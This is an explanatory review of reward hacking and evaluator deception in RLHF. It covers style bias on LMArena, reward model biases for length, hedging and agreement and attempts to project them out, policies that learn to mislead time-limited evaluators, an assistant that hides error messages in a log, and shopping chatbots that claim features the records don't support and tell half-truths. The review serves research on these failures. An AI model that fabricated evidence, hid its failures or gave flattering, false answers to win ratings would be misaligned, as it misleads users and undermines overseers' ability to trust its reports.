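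### Formatting and tone in public votes

Votes on LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, show the same preference among ordinary users. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score per model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment that gives style its own scores:

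P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ · z))).

Here s(A) and s(B) are the models' scores, z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains the weight of each difference. The adjustment divides each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens than between answers of 520 and 500.

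LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length and weights between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. One unit of the normalised length difference raises an even chance of winning to 56%, while one unit for lists adds less than a percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjustment probably also removes some real differences in quality, because an answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials.

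In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also estimated weights for emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to label the tone of each answer. Emojis had almost no weight (−0.004), while a very positive tone helped an answer and a neutral tone hurt it. Head-to-head, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. As a possible explanation, LMArena, now called Arena, suggests that some users had asked the model to make fun of them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, covering votes from April to July 2025, found that the style weights stayed fairly stable.

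A model tuned for such votes also caused a public dispute that month. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had entered the ranking in second place, with a score of 1417 that Meta's launch announcement credited to an "experimental chat version". On April 8, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the published contests showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

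The experimental version fell only from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style, so length and formatting explain little of the gap between it and the released version. It may have given better answers, or it may have pleased voters in ways the adjustment did not measure. Cheerfulness may be one of these, since the model dropped again when LMArena adjusted for tone, but its emojis probably helped little.

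Selection may also have raised Llama 4's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. Keeping the top scorer is best-of-N applied to whole models. If 27 variants were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points too high.

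### Tests of five reward models

Developers of reward models have known about length bias for years and have tried to train it away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this has worked. They chose four recent reward models at or near the top of a standard leaderboard, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). For comparison, they added an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

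The length test used school mathematics questions because a correct solution can be short or long. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each question 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each question. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose. The first two columns of figures below show how often each reward model did so for the concise and verbose versions.

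| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

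DeBERTa did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, so its 84% almost entirely reflects a preference for length. The four newer models were instead biased against length. Padding a correct solution made each of them more likely to score a short incorrect one above it, and AllenAI's model did little better than chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to overcorrection, since the developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers.

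Among answers to the same general instruction, however, all three Skywork models still gave slightly higher scores to longer ones, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. In the mathematics test, a fairly weak model wrote the padding, so some of the lost score may reflect muddled explanation rather than length, but a correct solution should still score higher than a wrong one even if its explanation is muddled.

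Fein and colleagues tested the effect of hedging on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer in two ways, one starting with "The answer is" and the other with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a plain wrong one, because a hedge at least warns the user. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 27% of the time.

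Wrong answers also scored higher without the hedge, except in one of 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark: AllenAI's model on a set of general-knowledge questions. The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding confident whether or not its answers were correct.

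To measure agreement, the team added a sentence suggesting an answer from the user. They kept only the questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, because deferring to the user might be reasonable on the others. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. DeBERTa favoured wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones, 63% against 60%. AllenAI's model favoured nearly every right suggestion and 58% of the wrong ones.

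Unlike Shapira and colleagues' test, this one compares short answers that leave little room for differences in tone, and the bias still appears. Model size may also matter more than it appeared to in their three reward models. Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured answers that agreed with the user's mistake about half as often as Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which shares its training recipe, though this is only one pair of models.

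Fein and colleagues also found two previously undocumented effects in reward models. One depends on where the user's question lists the correct option. When the options appeared in a running sentence, the newer models tended to favour the first, while DeBERTa tended to favour the last. Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points less accurate on mathematics questions when the correct option came last instead of first, but the order made no difference on a set of reasoning tasks.

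Rewards also correlate with how closely an answer matches the style of particular language models. The team took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each was under ten language models. An answer that is much more probable under one model than under the others is written in something like that model's style. The correlations between this measure and the reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations don't rule out that such text is simply better. If it isn't, a policy can raise its reward by imitating Qwen's phrasing.

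### Projecting a bias out of the reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so Fein and colleagues tried to fix models that were already trained. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a simple feature such as hedging may correspond to a single direction.

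To find that direction, the team takes a few hundred questions and runs the hedged and plain versions of the same answers through the reward model. They average the activations for each version, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Since the questions and answers match, whatever remains should mostly be hedging. For any new answer with activations h, they then compute

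h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where p is the direction, p · h measures how far the answer lies along it, and α sets how much to remove. At α = 1 nothing is left along p. The reward model's last layer then computes the score from h′ in the usual way.

For example, suppose the activations have only two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for correctness, and the score is correctness minus twice hedging. A hedged correct answer at (1, 3) scores 1, which is lower than the 2 scored by an unhedged wrong answer at (0, 2). Setting the hedging number to zero raises the correct answer's score to 3 and leaves the wrong answer's at 2.

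After the repair, the accuracy lost to a hedge shrank from 22.6 points on average to less than 2 in every model, and DeBERTa now gained slightly from hedges. The repair also revealed a more useful preference, previously masked by the blanket penalty on hedges, that reflected the reward model's own uncertainty. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 65% of the time when it could answer the question itself, and only 34% of the time when it couldn't.

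Removing the length direction raised AllenAI's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56% to 76%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71% to 81%, without lowering either model's accuracy on concise ones. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly improved. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 84% to 47%, as expected for a model that can't judge the mathematics. The results for position were less consistent. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 8.

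These repairs had little effect on general accuracy. On RewardBench2, a broad test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones, the five models averaged 70.1% before the repairs and 69.3% with the length, hedging and position directions all removed.

As a harder test, Fein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 attempts at new mathematics questions, with and without the length repair. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 33% to 36%. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. These models penalise length when someone deliberately pads a solution to nearly three times its original length, but ordinary samples may seldom differ that much. On general instructions, the repair slightly improved the choices of four of the five models and made AllenAI's worse.

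Removing a direction can also destroy information. In another experiment, the team attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how well the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with the correctness of its judgments. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. Developers therefore have to tune α for each reward model.

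The method did not fix the bias towards agreeing with the user. After the repair, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured a user's mistake on the reasoning tasks 16% of the time, down from 37%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user right, it favoured the user's answer only 17% of the time, down from 57%. On mathematics, AllenAI's model favoured more of the users' mistakes and far fewer of their corrections than before.

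The direction that the team removed separates agreement from disagreement, which is a useful distinction for a reward model because a user's suggestion is often evidence about the answer. The team would need a direction that separates agreeing with a mistake from agreeing with a truth. The classifiers they trained to tell those two apart from the activations scored between 0.49 and 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For hedged and plain answers, the range was 0.81 to 1. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement has the same problem.

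### Raters, synthetic labels and repairs as sources of bias

The preference for length comes partly from human raters, since it appears in WebGPT's annotations and in LMArena's votes. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared human votes from the Arena with judgments by GPT-4, which developers often use as a cheap substitute for annotators. Both favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4 usually did so more strongly. The answers people preferred averaged 192 words, against 160 for those they rejected, while the averages for GPT-4 were 325 and 239. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. The two sets of judgments cover different prompts and answers, but LMArena's near-zero weight for emojis also suggests that people don't favour them. A reward model that favours emojis therefore probably learned to do so from synthetic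 labels.

A small batch of machine-labelled comparisons could give a reward model a preference that most of its human raters don't share. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 72,000 pairs, after deleting every answer with bold text or lists, and then tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the answer with a list always won raised that to 77.5%. Adding the same number of pairs favouring bold text raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

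People, too, reward polish at the expense of truth. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

It is less clear why reward models penalise hedging. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers with an authoritative tone, at least in some versions of their analysis, but Fein and colleagues did not test their hedged answers on people. Skywork's developers used both human and AI judgments to curate their data, so the penalty could come from either. The position effect is unlikely to come from human ratings, because reward models rarely train on multiple-choice questions, and the language models they are built on are known to favour some positions. The bias towards Qwen's style may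 come from public preference data, much of which was generated by Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

Attempts to correct biases are a third source of bias. The newer models' penalty on padded solutions is probably one example, though Fein and colleagues had no earlier versions of those models for comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX before and after other researchers retrained it on data designed to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

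Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that correcting for length bias during reinforcement learning produced a new bias. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the team trained without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

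Two opposing biases can produce this result. Suppose the starting model gives long, hedged answers half the time and short, confident ones the other half, and the reward model adds a point for length and subtracts one for hedging. Both kinds of answer score the same, so training leaves them equally common. If a developer removes the point for length, short, confident answers score one point higher, and at β = 1 the trained policy gives them 73% of the time. Something similar may have happened in the experiment, because Skywork-Llama-8B penalises hedges heavily and removing a hedge also shortens the answer.

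Developers usually check a repair by scoring a fixed set of answers and confirming that length no longer predicts the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because the damage appears only in the new answers that the trained policy writes. They therefore recommend optimising at least two starting models against the repaired reward, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it worked. Fein and colleagues partly followed this approach with a best-of-64 test, which measured length and quality but not whether the selected answers had become more confident or more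 agreeable.

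## Answers that convince evaluators without being correct

Even an evaluator who cares only about correctness will reward a wrong answer if she can't find the mistake. Training then reinforces that answer just as it would a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks where they could compute correctness and compare it with people's verdicts.

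The first task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two options and argued for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had already settled which option was correct. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

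For the questions, the team tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the team based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63). The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs.

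To judge answers to the questions, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage while judging. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one, which gave them good reason to be careful. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator in either group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

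### More approval without more correct answers

Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 problems from each set, using four measures. Correctness is the share of answers that are right, and human approval is the share that evaluators believe are right. Evaluation error is the share of verdicts that are wrong in either direction. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, calculated only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

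| Task and reward | Correctness | Human approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | Little change | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | Little change | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | Little change | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

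Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on the general reward, evaluators accepted 47 of every 100 wrong answers before training and 70 afterwards. A developer who counted approvals would see 23 more successes per 100 questions, although the model still got every one wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up mistaken 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

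The evaluators were no less careful when judging the model's output after RLHF than before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question experiments and for 90% in programming.

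After RLHF, the wrong answers lost the signs that evaluators had used to spot them. Both versions of the model made up evidence when answering the questions, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the model defended one option throughout, cited plausible statistics or well-chosen fragments of the passage, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

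Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which is close to what the model had been rewarded for. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests and still convinced the evaluator. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

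### When evaluators see only part of the work

These evaluators saw the whole answer but had too little time to check it. In other cases, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, for example when an assistant runs commands in the background and the user reads only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF in such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the evaluator guesses what probably happened and rates the work by its expected value given that guess. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it trains the policy to make its work look as good as possible.

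Let J be the average true value of a policy's work and J_obs the average value it appears to have. The two differ only through the evaluator's mistakes:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Now compare the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, supposing that neither is both. The one that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overrating, less underrating, or both.

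Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better because it causes more overrating. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underrating, which is good in itself, at the expense of true value. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was sound and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

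One of their examples shows both problems. An assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install a second program that depends on it. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one. Successes always appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or failed and hid it.

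A user who sees a silent log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely in case A, where the second installation works half the time, and 90% likely in case B, where it works 10% of the time.

| What the assistant does | True value, A | Apparent value, A | True value, B | Apparent value, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
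| Tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, the best choice is to try openly, but RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the user values it at −2 because she is unsure what the silence means. She would have to be more than 83% sure that silence hides a failure before RLHF stopped rewarding the assistant for hiding errors. In case B, the best choice is to stop, but she distrusts silence so much that the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the visible attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything.

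The gap would close if the user knew exactly how the policy behaves and took that into account. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. In three of four simulated cases, the algorithm then chose the best action, which ordinary RLHF had not. It failed in case A because ratings based on the log were not enough to determine how much she minded hidden errors. With real evaluators, a developer would also have to find out what they believe.

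### Objections to the experiment

A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes the evaluators could do little more than search for key phrases. The limit is reasonable because many annotators and users are also in a hurry, but Wen and colleagues did not test how much of the effect would remain with more time. Their models were also small and old. A stronger model might argue better for a wrong answer, but it could also earn more approval by answering correctly.

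Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code. During reinforcement learning, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. In their check using GPT-4o, the model classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage. Because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

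They then reran the general-reward experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before choosing an option, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the passage.

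Chandna and colleagues report that the original team said it left the information out deliberately, because human evaluators often work with limited information too. This defends the reward model better than the policy, since a hurried annotator may well skip the source, but a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. The original paper doesn't mention that information was withheld from either one.

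The question-answering results are therefore evidence about cases where the policy can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish it from wrong ones. Such cases may be common on very hard problems, but they are not typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly the experiment shows it.

They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers that remained in their rerun had become more convincing. If evaluators had accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study, then out of every 100 answers they would have accepted 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones after it. Evaluators would have missed fewer mistakes in total, even though the remaining mistakes were harder to catch.

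This criticism applies less to the programming result, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward partly measured whether a program worked. Still, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment.

### Rewards that check the answer

If the problem comes from rewarding what evaluators believe, one remedy is to reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues tried this in a further experiment, rewarding the policy only for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards. Evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated about the programs. On the questions, they often found the explanations unconvincing and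 marked themselves unsure, because the reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers.

An automatic check has to be thorough to have this effect. The original programming reward was also automatic, but it used only two easy tests out of about 34. A program can pass those two and still fail on large or unusual inputs.

Rewarding correctness alone can make answers harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but people with limited time struggled to judge its solutions. As an alternative, the team first trains a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. A second model then learns two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded most for correct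 solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

Over these rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. In the helpful role, the model solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In the sneaky role, the model learned to fool an automatic judge and also became better at fooling people it had never trained against, which supports one step in the argument about RLHF. But its reward in that role explicitly favoured wrong answers, unlike in ordinary RLHF. The method also requires problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended advice.

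### Help for evaluators

When no program can check an answer, developers can try to make evaluators harder to fool. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out problems in code. On mistakes that models had made in ordinary use, reviewers preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless", so annotators miss mistakes in real training data as well as in timed experiments. The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

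The kind of help raters get also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Letting raters decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%.

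Showing raters the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on it too much, including when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who receives an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. An AI assistant that argues for its verdict can thus mislead an evaluator much as the policy she is checking can. Even the plain evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to make them less accurate. Jain and colleagues therefore conclude that developers need to keep adapting the help they provide.

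## Shopping advice rated before the outcome is known

AI critics and plain evidence can help an evaluator check an answer's content, but advice is harder to judge because its value depends on what happens after the user acts on it. A shopper may understand a recommendation and still not know whether the television suits her until it arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where they could measure customers' satisfaction with a chatbot's advice separately from how well their purchases served them.

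### The simulated shop

The shop sells ten kinds of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each customer chooses among three options of one kind, each with a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or its ability to play 3D films. The shop's records list every feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot can see these records but the customer can't, and in some scenarios she can't see the prices either. She needs one particular feature and may also want the lowest price, and the chatbot learns this only when she asks for help.

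Liang and colleagues score the benefit to the customer, which they call true utility, as follows:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement
- the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid, if the product meets her requirement.

In one scenario, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it and costs $1,860, option C has it and costs $1,438, and option B costs $1,010 but has no resolution listed. Suppose B turns out not to have 8K. Buying C then scores 1,438 / 1,438 = 1, buying A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1. The customer also rates the chatbot's service from 1 to 5, which the team rescales to between −1 and 1 so that the two measures are comparable.

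To produce training data, the team had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, play the customer. It consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and picked the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two chatbots, one based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the other on Llama 3 with 8 billion. In some runs they fitted a reward model and used reinforcement learning, and in others they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a reward model by making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

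### Higher ratings, worse purchases

When the simulated customer rated the purchase before learning how it had turned out, satisfaction rose throughout training and utility fell. The Llama 2 chatbot trained with reinforcement learning ended with an average rating of 0.97, equivalent to 4.94 out of 5, and an average utility of −0.71. Only a product that fails the requirement scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought one and would have been better off buying nothing. DPO did somewhat less damage, with a rating of 0.95 and a utility of −0.51. The same pattern appeared when Llama 3 recommended restaurants and online courses.

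The chatbots earned these ratings partly by claiming features that the records didn't support. In the television scenario, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest suitable option, so the customer bought it. In another scenario, none of the three televisions had 8K, but the chatbot said two did.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later counted such claims in *Machine Bullshit*, using the same shop and the same trained models. They edited the record of the cheapest product in each scenario so that the feature the customer wanted was present, unspecified or absent. The incentive to claim the feature is strongest for the cheapest product, because a customer who believes it has the feature expects the best possible bargain. The table shows how often the Llama 3 chatbot said the feature was present.

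| Shop's record of the feature | Before training | After training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so a chatbot that always claimed a product had the feature would be right 33% of the time. Before training, 73% of the chatbot's claims that a product had the feature matched the record. After training, only 39% did, so a customer could learn very little from hearing the claim.

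When the team asked the question in multiple-choice form, the trained model's probabilities were still related to the record, so training did not seem to have confused it about the facts. But its statements to customers followed those probabilities less closely. To measure this, the team defined an index equal to 1 minus the absolute correlation between the probability a model gives a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is 0 when the model's assertions follow its probabilities and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training on immediate ratings raised it by about 0.29.

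Misleading half-truths, such as citing a fund's strong past returns but omitting its high risk, also became 57.8 percentage points more frequent in the shop. Before training, an answer containing a half-truth was associated with a utility 0.49 lower than an otherwise similar answer without one. After training, the difference was 0.89. These results are less certain than the counts of false claims, because another language model labelled the half-truths and people applying the same categories often disagreed. On tests outside the shop, half-truths increased by only 4 to 8 points.

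### Ratings as forecasts

A customer who rates advice before the product arrives is rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, which is based mostly on information from the chatbot. Suppose she wants an 8K television, but none of the available ones has 8K. Buying one with 8K would give her a utility of 1, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot admits that none has 8K, she buys nothing and expects 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K and she is 90% sure it is right, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She will rate the false claim higher, although acting on it actually leaves her with −1. A more confident claim raises her forecast further but doesn't change her actual utility.

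Telling raters to value accuracy doesn't solve this. The rating form in the experiment reserved the top score for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information" and the bottom one for misleading or incorrect information, but the simulated customer couldn't tell which it had received. In Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message, the evaluator didn't know about something that had already happened. Here the evaluator needs to know a result that hasn't happened yet, so even a full record of the chatbot's work might not be enough.

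### Showing the outcome before the rating

Liang and colleagues address this by letting the evaluator see an outcome before she rates the advice. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical, so they simulate the outcome. After the customer consults the chatbot and makes a decision, a world model (a model that predicts the consequences of actions) generates the result, such as a television that turns out to be 4K. The evaluator sees both the conversation and the result before giving a rating or choosing between two shops. The rest of the training stays the same. The team calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

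In the partial version, the customer learns only about the option she chose, while in the full version she learns about all three. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with the full version's figures taken from the first draft of *RLHS* (2025).

| What the customer knows when judging | Rating, reinforcement learning | Utility, reinforcement learning | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
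| Only the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| The outcome for the chosen option | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| The facts about all three options | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

With both training methods, the chatbot with the highest rating was the worst for customers, and the one with the lowest rating was the best. A developer who chose by satisfaction alone would have released the worst one.

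Chatbots trained with partial hindsight can still gain by leaving out alternatives whose outcomes the customer never sees. In one scenario, the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot mentioned only A, which the customer bought for a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. The racks were adjustable, as promised, so nothing in the outcome revealed that she had overpaid.

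An inaccurate simulator can still improve on the customer's forecast, provided the chatbot can't influence its errors. Liang and colleagues ensure this by excluding the conversation from the world model's input when it predicts the result. Suppose the simulator is wrong about a product's features 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. A television without 8K then has an average simulated utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. An honest answer that leads to no purchase still beats the false claim, though by 0.6 instead of 1, and would do so until the simulator was wrong half the time. The chatbot no longer gains by sounding more confident, because its confidence doesn't change the television's simulated features.

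The team tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small model they were training. Its simulated outcomes were less accurate, but with reinforcement learning the final utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large world model and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

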